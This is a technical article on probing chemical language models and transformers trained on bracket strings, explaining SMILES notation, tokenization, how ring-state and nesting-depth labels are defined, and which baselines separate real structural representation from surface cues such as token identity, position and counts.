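# Separating structure from visible symbols when probing models of bracket and SMILES strings

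## SMILES strings, linear probes and the problem of visible symbols

SMILES, the Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, is a notation for writing a molecule as one line of text. Weininger introduced it in 1988 in *SMILES, a Chemical Language and Information System*, and chemists still use it to store and exchange structures. Because SMILES strings are text, researchers can train the same kind of neural network on them as on English. Such a network, called a chemical language model, learns from a large collection of molecules to fill in missing symbols or predict the next one. People use these models to propose new molecules and to predict properties such as solubility.

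Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* that some in the field question whether chemical language models learn chemical features or merely exploit surface patterns in the string. A common test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some structural fact, such as whether the text has opened a ring and not yet closed it, from the network's internal numbers. But SMILES marks much of a molecule's structure with visible symbols, so a probe can score well just by recognising them.

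### How SMILES writes a molecule

Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is written `CC(=O)O` in SMILES. Each letter here stands for a carbon or oxygen atom. The string omits hydrogens because software can infer them from the number of bonds each atom normally forms. Two adjacent atoms share a single bond unless `=` between them marks a double bond or `#` a triple bond. Parentheses enclose a branch, which is attached to the atom just before the opening parenthesis. In acetic acid, the second carbon therefore has a double bond to the oxygen inside the parentheses and a single bond to the oxygen after them. Branches can also be nested. The *SMILES Tutorial* from Daylight, a chemical software company, gives the example `CCCC(C(=O)O)CCC`, in which the nesting depth, the number of parentheses open after the current symbol, reaches two.

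To write a ring as linear text, the writer cuts one of its bonds and puts the same digit after each of the two atoms that the bond joined. Cyclohexane, six carbons in a ring, becomes `C1CCCCC1`. The first 1 opens a ring bond and the second closes it. The digit can then be reused, so two linked cyclohexane rings can be written `C1CCCCC1C1CCCCC1`. The digits mark a bond, which need not belong to a ring. The chapter *SMILES* of Daylight's manual gives the example `C1.C1`, where a dot separates two carbons and the digits join them again to make ethane, which has no ring. Ring state, the label that will matter most below, is whether any ring bond is open after the current token (some authors record which digits are open instead).

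In SMILES, benzene is written `c1ccccc1`. The lowercase letters mark aromatic atoms, which belong to certain rings whose bonding electrons spread around the whole ring. This notation is a convenience, since `C1=CC=CC=C1` is also valid for benzene. Square brackets enclose one atom and details that the letter alone omits, such as a charge, an isotope or attached hydrogens. Pyrrole, a five-membered aromatic ring with one nitrogen, is written `[nH]1cccc1`, where `[nH]` means that the nitrogen carries a hydrogen.

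### One molecule, many strings

A SMILES string follows a walk through the molecule that may start at any atom and take the branches in any order. Ethanol, for example, can be written `CCO`, `OCC` or `C(O)C`. This is inconvenient for databases, so chemistry software includes an algorithm that picks one valid string as the canonical SMILES. The choice depends on the software, so Heidenreich (2026) kept to one exact version of his toolkit in *Where to Cut, How Deep*.

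With randomized SMILES, by contrast, a program varies the walk to produce several strings per molecule, usually to enlarge a training set. Bjerrum (2017), in *SMILES Enumeration as Data Augmentation for Neural Network Modeling of Molecules*, made one dataset 130 times larger this way and raised R², a measure of how well predictions fit the data, from 0.56 to 0.66 on test molecules.

Canonical strings start and branch in regular ways, so a symbol's position can indicate its role in the molecule, and a model trained only on them may come to depend on that regularity. Kenneth and colleagues studied MolFormer, a model trained on canonical strings, and found that rewriting a molecule as a valid but non-canonical string disturbed the model's internal representations more than invalid strings did. In *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, Sieben and Zimmermann (2026) found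 that different SMILES strings for the same molecule produced very different embeddings (the model's output vectors for a whole molecule) in all their models, and that training on randomized strings did not meaningfully help. A good deal of what these networks represent is therefore about how the molecule is spelled.

### What counts as a symbol

A network takes numbers as input, so a tokenizer first cuts the string into pieces, called tokens, and gives each distinct token a number. The simplest tokenizers treat every character as a token. They split `Cl`, chlorine, into `C` and `l`, which gives the `C` in chlorine the same token as a carbon atom. The survey *From Words to Molecules* (2024) lists such splits as errors, with `Br` as its example. A character-level tokenizer also gives the 4 in the ammonium ion `[NH4+]`, which counts hydrogens, the same number as a 4 that marks a ring closure.

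Chemistry-aware tokenizers avoid this. The usual kind, called atom-wise in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan, 2024), keeps `Cl` whole and treats each pair of square brackets and its contents as a single token, so `[nH]` is one symbol. However, its vocabulary can never list every possible square-bracket atom. Wadell and colleagues propose a two-step alternative, which first finds the atoms and then splits the square-bracket ones into parts. It needs 165 tokens and still separates `Sc`, a sulfur bonded to an aromatic carbon, from `[Sc]`, the metal scandium. They count this ambiguity more than half a million times in PubChem, a large public database.

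Other tokenizers merge symbols that often occur next to each other into longer tokens. Heidenreich found that byte-pair encoding, the standard such method, builds some tokens that span whole rings. If a ring opens and closes inside one token, no token boundary falls where the ring is open, so the ring state at those boundaries never records it as open. Readers therefore need to know the tokenizer to interpret a score for "ring state". Jindal and Ju (2026), for instance, trained the 53,000-parameter SMILES generator in *SMolLM* on single characters, with a vocabulary of 50.

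### Bracket strings, the simpler case

Much of the difficulty also arises in bracket strings, which involve no chemistry. A bracket string is a string of correctly nested brackets, such as `(())()`, or `([])()` with two types. The set of all such strings is a Dyck language. Nesting depth goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, never falls below zero, and ends at zero. With one type of bracket, a running count of the depth is enough to check the nesting. With two types, the order of the open brackets also matters, since after `([` the only legal closing bracket is `]`, which the count alone can't determine.

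Bracket strings make a good test bed because a program can generate any number of them and label every position exactly. SMILES parentheses behave the same way, but ring-closure digits do not. Depth-First's *SMILES Formal Grammar Revisited* (2020) gives a grammar in which one rule produces both parentheses of a branch, while a ring-closure number enters without its partner. Ring bonds may also cross. Daylight's manual gives cubane, a cube of eight carbons, as `C12C3C4C1C5C4C3C25`, where bond 3 opens after bond 1 and is still open when bond 1 closes. The same digit also both opens and closes a ring bond, whereas brackets use a separate symbol for each.

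### From tokens to activations

Most current chemical language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, which is the same wherever that token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Attention uses only earlier positions in models that generate strings, but positions in both directions in models that fill in masked symbols. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the activation, and a probe takes this activation as its input.

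In the standard design, each step adds its output to the vector already present. The token's starting vector is therefore still part of the sum several layers later, and unless later additions cancel it, one can usually tell from the activations which token is at that position. So a network that has computed ring state normally carries it in the same vector as the identity of the current symbol.

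A linear probe is about the simplest reader one can build. For a yes-or-no label such as ring state it computes

$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at position $i$, $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h_i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher leaves the network untouched, fits $w$ and $b$ on positions with known labels, and measures accuracy on strings kept aside. Labels with several values, such as nesting depth, need one weight vector per value or an ordinary linear regression. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, fitted a separate probe at each layer, which indicates where in the stack the information is easiest to read.

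The argument for a linear probe is that it can do little computing of its own, so a high score should reflect work already done by the network. This holds for labels that require combining several symbols, but not for labels that can be guessed from a single symbol. The activation is the token's starting vector $e$ plus whatever the layers have added, so the probe's sum contains the term $w \cdot e$, which depends only on the token. If the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, random starting vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, and some choice of $w$ then gives every token any score one likes. A linear probe can therefore implement a complete lookup table from tokens to labels, even if the network has learned nothing.

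A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approaches the activations without a label. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a few active units chosen from a large stock, and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Each unit is called a latent. Kenneth and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Varadi and colleagues instead set negative values to zero and added a penalty on the total activity; their SAEs had between 2,048 and 8,192 latents per layer. Researchers work out what a latent responds to only after training, and it is often a type of symbol. In MolFormer, which has twelve layers, Kenneth and colleagues found that nearly half the latents up to layer 9 responded mainly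 to atom tokens. Latents with mixed responses became as common only in the last layer. The tally covers broad types of token, not exact identity, but it is consistent with symbols remaining identifiable deep into the network.

### The letter c and the open ring

Benzene and cyclohexane have the same ring state at every position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
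| Benzene | c | 1 | c | c | c | c | c | 1 |
| Cyclohexane | C | 1 | C | C | C | C | C | 1 |
| Ring bond open after the token | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Five of benzene's six carbons lie where a ring bond is open. Suppose a probe has learned to answer "open" at a lowercase c and "not open" at every other token. On benzene alone, it gets six of eight positions right, the same as answering "open" throughout. When acetic acid is included, whose seven tokens all lie outside any ring, the probe gets 13 of 15 right, while the best constant answer gets 9. That score could suggest that the probe detects rings, but the same rule gets only two of eight positions right on cyclohexane, whose carbons are written with an uppercase C. The digit is the poorest cue in the table because it appears once where the ring has just opened and once where it has just closed.

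The same problem appears in published results. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, trained linear probes to detect 78 substructures, from rings to acid groups, in whole molecules, using eight trained models and six with random weights. The random models already encoded rings well in their first layer, though not the other substructures. For aromatic rings, Karnysheva and colleagues suggest that the lowercase letters are the likely reason. Lowercase letters cannot be the full explanation, since the random models also did well on aliphatic (non-aromatic) rings, which mostly use capitals. The ring-closure digits are an obvious candidate there. Sieben and Zimmermann describe their own untrained network as roughly a random projection of token counts, and such counts would be enough to reveal that a molecule contains a `c` or a `1`.

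So the same probe accuracy can have two explanations. The model may have detected that a ring bond opened and carried that information forward to the current token. Or the activation may just identify the current token, which happens to correlate with ring state in the test strings. Only the first explanation would be evidence of what the model learned in training and a reason to expect the probe to keep working when the ring is cyclohexane.

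## Defining the structural label and listing what gives it away

To tell those two explanations apart, a researcher first has to define exactly what the probe predicts. "Ring state" can mean whether any ring bond is open, how many are open, which digits are open, or whether the current atom belongs to a ring in the molecule. Jindal and Ju found that probes on their SMILES generator predicted ring state with up to 97.6% accuracy, but the first version of their paper doesn't define the term. Without a definition, readers can't work out how accurate a prediction from the current symbol alone would be.

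### Four labels on one molecule

Benzimidazole, the molecule in Jindal and Ju's overview figure, consists of a six-membered and a five-membered aromatic ring that share a bond. One valid string for it is `c1ccc2[nH]cnc2c1`, which has 13 tokens if `[nH]` counts as one. In the table below, a dash marks tokens that are not atoms.

| Position | Token | Any ring bond open after | Number open after | Digits open after | Number open before | Atom in a ring |
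|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | no | 0 | none | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 3 | c | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | c | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | c | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 2 | yes | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | – |
| 7 | [nH] | yes | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 8 | c | yes | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 9 | n | yes | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 10 | c | yes | 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 11 | 2 | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
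| 12 | c | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 13 | 1 | no | 0 | none | 1 | – |

All nine atoms belong to a ring, including the first `c`, where no ring bond is open yet because the digit that opens it is the next token.

The opposite mismatch occurs in branches. In `C1CC(C)CC1`, a five-carbon ring with one extra carbon attached, the carbon in parentheses lies outside the ring although ring bond 1 is open there. The same molecule can be written `C1CC(CC1)C`, where the first carbon inside the parentheses is a ring atom. Both strings begin with the same six tokens, `C1CC(C`, so the tokens a left-to-right model has read by that carbon don't determine whether the carbon is in the ring. A probe for ring membership that does well at such positions is relying on how people or programs usually write molecules.

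Ring membership describes the molecule, unlike the other three labels, which describe the string. *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* (O'Boyle, 2012) lists `C1.C12.O2` as a valid way to write ethanol. Ethanol has no ring, yet a ring bond is open after six of the string's nine tokens.

The choice of digits also depends on the writer. The blog post *Reduce, recycle and reuse bond closure symbols?* (baoilleach, 2012) gives `C1CC1c1ccccc1` and `C1CC1c2ccccc2` as two spellings of one molecule. They have the same number of open ring bonds at every position, but in the second ring the open digit is 1 in one string and 2 in the other. Readers of the blog voted eight to three for reusing digits, and O'Boyle's proposed standard likewise uses the lowest free digit.

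Sometimes the spelling changes whether a ring bond is open. A commenter on the same post gives `C1CCCC11CCCC1`, in which the digit 1 closes one ring and then opens another on the same atom, leaving no ring bond open between those two digits. O'Boyle's standard puts openings before closings, which gives `C1CCCC21CCCC2`, with two ring bonds open at the same point. Anyone who labels strings therefore has to record which software wrote them.

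### Before or after the current token

A label can describe the string just before the current token or just after it. In the benzimidazole table, the "before" column is the "number open after" column moved down by one row. The two versions differ only at the ring-closure digits. For "any ring bond open", the opening 1 gets "no" before and "yes" after, and the closing 1 gets the reverse.

If a probe that had learned the "after" version perfectly were scored against "before" labels, it would get 11 of 13 positions right on benzimidazole for whether any ring bond is open, and 9 of 13 for how many are open. Someone who didn't suspect a mismatch could easily conclude that the model has only partly learned ring structure.

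Labeling each token with the ring state after it suits models that generate strings, because the model uses the activation at one token to choose the next, and that choice depends on everything written so far. Labeling with the state before the token is useful at the digits themselves, because a 1 closes a ring bond if bond 1 is already open and opens one otherwise. Varadi and colleagues needed to tell opening digits from closing ones when they paired each closing digit or parenthesis with its opener to measure how much attention each part of their model gave to the right earlier token.

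It is also easy to misalign labels and activations by one token. The tokenizer in *Text-Guided Molecule Generation with Diffusion Language Model* (2024) puts a start marker before the first atom, and an end marker and padding after the last token. The seventh activation therefore belongs to the molecule's sixth token, and a script that ignores the start marker pairs every activation with the wrong label.

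### Nesting depth, and ring bonds that cross

Benzimidazole's string has no parentheses, so its nesting depth is zero throughout. The branched example from earlier, `CCCC(C(=O)O)CCC`, has 15 tokens with these depths:

| Token | C | C | C | C | ( | C | ( | = | O | ) | O | ) | C | C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
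| Depth before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions differ only at the four parentheses. Depth, too, describes the string rather than the molecule, since the oxygen of ethanol is at depth zero in `CCO` and depth one in `C(O)C`.

Parentheses always nest, but ring bonds may cross, as they do in cubane. Daylight gives a simpler case, `C12CCCCC1CCCC2`, which is decalin, two six-carbon rings that share a bond. Bond 1 opens first and closes first, while bond 2 is still open. Decalin can also be written as `C1CC2CCCCC2CC1`, where bond 2 opens and closes inside bond 1. In both strings, the first closure reduces the number of open ring bonds from two to one, but it leaves bond 2 open in the crossing string and bond 1 open in the nested one.

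Ring digits also apply across parentheses. A commenter on baoilleach wished that a digit's meaning stopped at the end of its branch, so that `C1C(C1CC1)CC1` and `C1C(C2CC2)CC1` would describe the same molecule. They describe different molecules because the second 1 in the first string closes the bond that opened outside the parentheses.

The simplest way to think of a ring digit is as an on/off switch, independent of the other digits and flipped each time the digit occurs. Let $o_i$ and $c_i$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $i$ tokens, and $n_{k,i}$ the number of times ring-closure digit $k$ has occurred among them. Then

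$$\text{depth}_i = o_i - c_i, \qquad s_{k,i} = n_{k,i} \bmod 2, \qquad \text{number open}_i = \sum_k s_{k,i}$$

where $s_{k,i}$ is 1 if bond $k$ is open and 0 if it is not. For the "before" versions, replace $i$ with $i-1$. The list of switches holds more information than their sum: three digits allow eight combinations of open bonds but only four totals, and "any ring bond open" reduces these to a yes or no. A model could predict the total well and still not know which digit it may close next.

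### What the string gives away

The formulas above use only prefix counts, the number of times each token has occurred so far, regardless of order. Prefix counts therefore fully determine nesting depth and every ring label except ring membership. If a network represents separate counts of opening and closing parentheses, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and predict a depth that the network never computed. Such counts need not come from training, as Sieben and Zimmermann's description of their untrained network suggests.

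Ring bonds are less exposed to this, because a linear probe cannot tell from a raw count whether it is odd or even. With a single digit in use, the bond is open at a count of 1 and closed at 0 and 2, and no weighted sum with a cut-off separates 1 from both 0 and 2. The total number of ring digits so far is even less informative, because after two of them either no bond is open (`1…1`) or two are (`1…2`).

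Some labels do depend on order. In a bracket string with two types, `([()` and `[(()` have the same length, bracket counts, depth and last token, but the next legal closing bracket is `]` in the first and `)` in the second. If a probe can predict this bracket in strings where those cues don't help, the model tracks more than totals.

Token identity reveals part of nearly every label, and which part depends on whether the label describes the state before or after the token. Depth is at least one after an opening parenthesis or before a closing one, but it may be zero before an opening parenthesis or after a closing one. Digits also reveal something about the number of open ring bonds. If the software always takes the lowest free digit, a 3 that opens a bond means that bonds 1 and 2 are also open, so the total is at least three. If the software never reuses digits, the same 3 means only that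 two ring bonds opened earlier, and both may have closed.

Letter case matters most for ring membership. In benzimidazole, the rule "lowercase means in a ring" is correct at all nine atoms, and "lowercase means a ring bond is open" is correct at eight. An untrained network can pass this cue on, and Karnysheva and colleagues found that pre-training slightly lowered the scores for aromatic and aliphatic rings in the upper layers of all but one model. A score that does not improve with training is hardly evidence of what the model learned from it.

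Position is a weaker cue, but it applies to every string. A valid SMILES string begins with an atom, so the first token has depth zero and no open ring bond, and every branch and ring bond has closed by the last token. Open bonds and deep branches must therefore lie in between. A network may well represent position explicitly. Kenneth and colleagues found a latent in the first layer of MolFormer that responds to `C` more strongly towards the end of the string, and one in the sixth layer that responds to `)` more strongly towards the start. The second latent's activity had an average rank correlation of −0.99 with position. They found such latents mostly in the early layers. A probe on those layers could learn that closing parentheses early in a string tend to have a certain depth, without counting branches.

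String length gives the label away in a similar way, because larger molecules tend to have more rings and branches. Across acetic acid (seven tokens, no ring) and benzimidazole, a rule that answers "open" at every token of strings longer than ten tokens, and nowhere else, is right at 18 of 20 positions, while the best constant answer is right at 11. A left-to-right model has no direct access to the final length, but a model that sees the whole string does, and so does any probe on activations averaged over a molecule.

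Neighbouring tokens can also reveal depth. The group `(=O)` is very common in drug-like molecules, and its `O` always has a depth of at least one. A model can get that right just by recognising the two preceding tokens, `(=`. Kenneth and colleagues describe a ninth-layer latent that follows exactly this motif. It would correlate with nesting depth in most datasets, but it would not help with a long branch of plain carbons. Neighbours reveal less about ring bonds, since a `c` right after a `2` may be just inside a ring or just past its closing digit.

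### Digits that have nothing to do with rings

The grammar in Daylight's *smiles atoms* allows a number for each of the mass, hydrogen count and charge inside square brackets. For example, `[13CH4]` is methane with a carbon-13 atom. A character-level tokenizer gives the 3 in `[NH3+]` the same token as ring-closure digit 3. *Text-Guided Molecule Generation with Diffusion Language Model* cites this ambiguity as a reason for treating each atom group as one unit.

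First, this can make the labels wrong. The string `C(C(=O)O)[NH3+]` has no ring, but a script that treats every digit as opening or closing a ring bond would mark ring bond 3 as open for the last three characters. In `[13CH4]`, it would mark three ring bonds as open. Ring numbers above nine cause a related error because SMILES writes them with a percent sign. In the manual's example `C2%13%24`, one atom carries ring closures 2, 13 and 24, but a script working on single characters could read `%13` as digits 1 and 3. The safe procedure is to parse the string with atoms and ring numbers intact, compute the label, and then copy it onto the characters.

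Tokenization also changes how often each label value occurs. Jindal and Ju's model reads single characters, so `[nH]` takes up four positions and benzimidazole has 16 tokens. Two ring bonds are open after eight of those 16 tokens, compared with five of 13 when `[nH]` is a single token. Accuracies from the two tokenizations are therefore not directly comparable, even if both papers use the same definition and the same molecules.

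### Models that read in both directions

For MolFormer and other models that fill in masked symbols, cues to the right of the current token matter too. In a valid string, the text to the right determines the ring labels just as well as the text to the left. Since every ring bond must close, bond $k$ is open if an odd number of $k$'s remain to the right. At the `n` in position 9 of benzimidazole, one 2 and one 1 remain, so both bonds are open. Likewise, nesting depth is the number of closing parentheses to the right minus the number of opening ones.

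Ring membership changes even more. The carbon after `C1CC(` could not be classified from the preceding text, but a model that can see whether `)` or `C1)` follows it has enough information to classify it. A digit directly after an atom nearly always means the atom is in a ring, except in unusual strings like the ethanol one above. For these models, a control must therefore hold more than the preceding text fixed.

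The table below roughly grades each cue for ordinary strings of drug-like molecules and, in the last row, for strings with two bracket types. "Exact" means that the cue determines the label. The strength of the other cues has to be measured in each dataset. Where prefix counts are exact, strings with the same counts always have the same label, so the probe needs to be compared with a linear predictor that receives only the counts. For models that read in both directions, every control must also cover the text to the right.

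| Label | Current token | Lowercase letters | Position and length | Neighbouring tokens | Prefix counts | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ring bond open | some | strong | some | weak | exact (odd or even) | test rings in uppercase; hold token and position fixed |
| Number of ring bonds open | some | some | some | weak | exact (odd or even) | renumber digits; hold token, position and length fixed |
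| Which digits are open | some | weak | some | weak | exact (odd or even) | renumber digits at random; score each digit separately |
| Atom belongs to a ring | strong | strong | weak | some | some | score uppercase atoms only; include non-ring atoms where a ring bond is open |
| Nesting depth | some | weak | some | some | exact (subtraction) | score away from parentheses; hold position fixed; compare with counts |
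| Next legal closing bracket | exact at opening brackets | – | weak | some | some | score at closing brackets; hold counts and depth fixed |

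## Measuring what the string and an untrained network already give

To judge a reported probe accuracy of 90%, a reader needs to know how accurate a predictor could be using surface cues alone. Grades like "some" and "strong" don't help much with this. A baseline is a predictor that is given only one cue and scored on the same strings and with the same metric as the probe, so that the two can be compared. The simplest baseline always gives the same answer. Others use more and more of the string, and the most demanding is the untrained network itself.

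### The most frequent label and the current token

The majority baseline gives every position whichever label is most common. The token-lookup baseline gives each position the most common label for its token. Its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_v p(v)\,\max_y p(y \mid v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of positions that hold token $v$, and $p(y \mid v)$ is the share of those positions that have label $y$. No predictor that sees only the current token can beat this on the strings that supplied the frequencies. A probe that scores higher must be using something else in the activation, though that may be no more than the position.

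Take benzimidazole, acetic acid and cyclohexane, which have 28 tokens between them, and ask whether any ring bond is open after each token.

| Token | Positions | Open | Not open | Lookup right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `C` | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| `c` | 7 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| `1` | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `2` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `[nH]` and `n` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `O` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| `(`, `)` and `=` | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
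| All | 28 | 17 | 11 | 22 |

Answering "open" everywhere is right at 17 of 28 positions (61%), and the lookup is right at 22 (79%). The lookup's six errors are the first `c` of benzimidazole, three uppercase carbons outside any open ring bond, and two of the four `1`s. A probe with 79% accuracy on these strings would therefore not be evidence that the model tracks rings.

The baseline has to use the same metric as the probe. Some papers report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on "open" and "not open" positions so that the common label doesn't dominate. By that measure, the constant answer drops to 50%. The best lookup table gets 76%, but only by answering "not open" at every `1`, because a correct answer on the rarer label now counts for more.

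### Position, neighbouring tokens and memorisation

A lookup table can also use two cues at once, such as the token and its position, or the token and the previous token. The table below gives the results for the same three molecules. The middle column shows how each predictor does on the strings it learned from. For the last column, each predictor learns from two molecules and predicts labels for the third, using the most common label for any combination it hasn't seen.

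| Predictor sees | Same three molecules | Molecule left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority label) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Token | 22 of 28 (79%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Token and previous token | 25 of 28 (89%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Token and position | 28 of 28 (100%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

The token-and-position table has 26 entries for 28 tokens, so its perfect score shows only that it stored the answers. On a new molecule, the token lookup does worse than a constant answer, mainly because `C` lies outside any ring in acetic acid but mostly at open positions in cyclohexane. Three molecules can show how the calculation works, but these percentages are not evidence about real SMILES data.

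With thousands of molecules, a token table has plenty of examples for every common entry, but larger tables still have too few. Jindal and Ju's vocabulary of 50 characters allows 125,000 windows of three, many of which will never occur in the training strings. A small classifier that receives the last $n$ tokens works better than a table, and the researcher can raise $n$ until accuracy on unseen molecules stops improving. For the position baseline, it helps to group neighbouring positions. Baselines for models that read in both directions also need the distance from the end and the tokens to the right.

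Position alone can give accuracy well above chance. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to predict nesting depth, from zero to ten, in strings with two bracket types. Guessing at random among the 11 depths gives 9.1% accuracy, while a baseline that uses only position gets 24.2%.

### Why counts give depth away

The next baseline is a linear predictor that receives only the prefix counts. It always gives the exact nesting depth, because depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, whatever their type.

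A transformer gets something very close to these counts from a single attention step. Yao and colleagues published a construction in 2021 that shows how, and Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, review it. It uses one attention head, the unit that computes one weighted mixture of earlier positions. The head gives equal weight to every token so far and contributes +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. At position $t$ it outputs

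$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} u(x_i) = \frac{o_t - c_t}{t} = \frac{\text{depth}_t}{t}$$

where $u(x_i)$ is the contribution of token $x_i$, and $o_t$ and $c_t$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far.

This is depth divided by position, so different depths can give the same output. After `()(` the depth is one and the position three, and after `()()((` the depth is two and the position six, so the head outputs one third both times. A linear probe on this output can detect perfectly whether any bracket is open, because the output is zero only at depth zero. To recover the exact depth, the model must also use position. In the construction, the feed-forward step does this and produces a separate vector for each depth. A second attention layer then uses these vectors to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

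Trained networks learn something similar to the construction. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on strings with 20 bracket types. Its first attention head spread its attention over the whole preceding string, with extra weight on the start marker, and placed opening and closing brackets on opposite sides. It also passed on bracket type and position, which the construction doesn't need. In the first layer of Jiang's depth-trained transformer, all four heads averaged the preceding tokens almost evenly, with slightly more weight on recent ones.

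An untrained network can do much of this by accident. A head computes its attention weights from scores, and with small random starting weights the scores are all close to zero. The head then gives nearly equal weight to every earlier token. If $e_v$ is the starting vector of token $v$, $W$ the head's random matrix and $n_{v,t}$ the number of times $v$ has occurred, the head outputs roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} W e_{x_i} = \sum_v \frac{n_{v,t}}{t}\, W e_v$$

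When attention in an untrained left-to-right network is close to uniform, the output at each position contains the count of each token so far, divided by position and written in a random direction. Any position vectors add a term that is the same for every string. If the output has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, a linear probe can almost always separate these directions and subtract closers from openers, which gives nesting depth divided by position. Finding nesting depth in such a network is therefore unsurprising, but the size of the effect has to be measured, because how close the attention comes to uniform depends on how the researcher sets the random weights.

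### Why counts don't give ring bonds away so easily

A linear predictor on counts fails on ring bonds because a weighted sum can't separate odd from even. Adding the token and position as inputs doesn't fix this, as three positions in ethylcyclopentane, `C1CCCC1CC`, a five-carbon ring with two more carbons attached, are enough to prove.

| | Position 1 | Position 5 | Position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
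| Current token | `C` | `C` | `C` |
| `C` so far | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| `1` so far | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ring bond open | no | yes | no |

Each number in the middle column, including the position 5 itself, is the average of the numbers at positions 1 and 9. The same is true of any weighted sum of these numbers, so a cut-off that puts positions 1 and 9 on the "no" side must put position 5 there too. The current token doesn't help, because it is `C` at all three positions. A linear predictor that receives the token, the position and every prefix count therefore still gets at least one of the three wrong.

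Dividing the counts by position, as a uniform head does, isn't enough by itself. The share of `1`s is 0, then 1/5, then 2/9, so the open position's share falls between those of the two closed positions. A predictor given both the share and the position can get all three right. This is a good reason to run the baseline instead of relying on the algebra.

Jiang's experiments show the same difference between the two kinds of label. In one task, the label at each position in a string of zeros and ones was whether the number of ones so far was odd. This matches the ring-bond label if 1 stands for the digit of interest and 0 for every other token. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on this task and on nesting depth, then fitted linear probes after each layer. The scores below are averages over four training runs, where 0 is a random guess and 1 is a perfect probe.

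| Label | After layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The probe can read depth after one layer. Odd-or-even takes all four layers, and the runs differed widely in the middle ones. These networks were trained on the same label that the probe predicted, so the table shows how much computation each label takes, not what a network encodes without being trained on it. A smaller test, with two runs, comes closer to measuring that. It used two pretrained language models, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, which Jiang left unchanged. Accuracy at the best layer was 73% and 76% for depth, where chance is 9%, and 55% and 56% for odd-or-even, where chance is 50%.

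Probing is easier on SMILES strings than on strings of random zeros and ones, because a given ring digit rarely occurs more than a few times. For a count $n$ of 0, 1 or 2, the expression $\max(0, n) - 2\max(0, n-1)$ equals 0, 1 and 0, which is exactly the ring state. A single unit of an ordinary feed-forward step can compute either term. A random feed-forward step has hundreds of units with different slopes and cut-offs, and a linear probe might well be able to combine their outputs to get the ring state. So a linear probe could recover ring state in simple molecules from an untrained network, even though a linear function of the counts can't.

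### Is counting a shortcut?

With one bracket type, nesting depth is the number of openers minus the number of closers so far. Jiang confirmed this at 17,844 positions without an error and treats depth as a running state like any other. It is hard to say what the model should do other than count, which is also what a person asked for the depth would do. Calling this a shortcut is misleading because there is no deeper method that the model has avoided.

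A probe may recover nesting depth by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets, even if the network holds only those two counts. Reporting that "the model represents nesting depth" would then credit the model with a subtraction the probe performed. If an untrained network of the same design also holds the counts, training had little to do with the result. Neither possibility shows that the trained model ignores depth, but a high probe score alone can't establish that it represents depth. Testing that requires comparing the score with the counts baseline and later changing the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

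The count may also be less reliable on unfamiliar strings. One unmatched bracket shifts a uniform average by 1/40 at position 40, but by only 1/120 at position 120. In Jiang's tests, the transformer was trained on strings of length 40 and got only 37% of depths right at length 120. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory token by token, got 62%. The smaller shift would explain part of that gap, but the longer strings also contain positions that were absent from the transformer's training, which could also contribute. Jiang tried two other ways of encoding position, and neither closed the gap. Friedman and colleagues found a milder failure in their models, which chose the right closing bracket almost every time on new arrangements of brackets but only about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than the training set.

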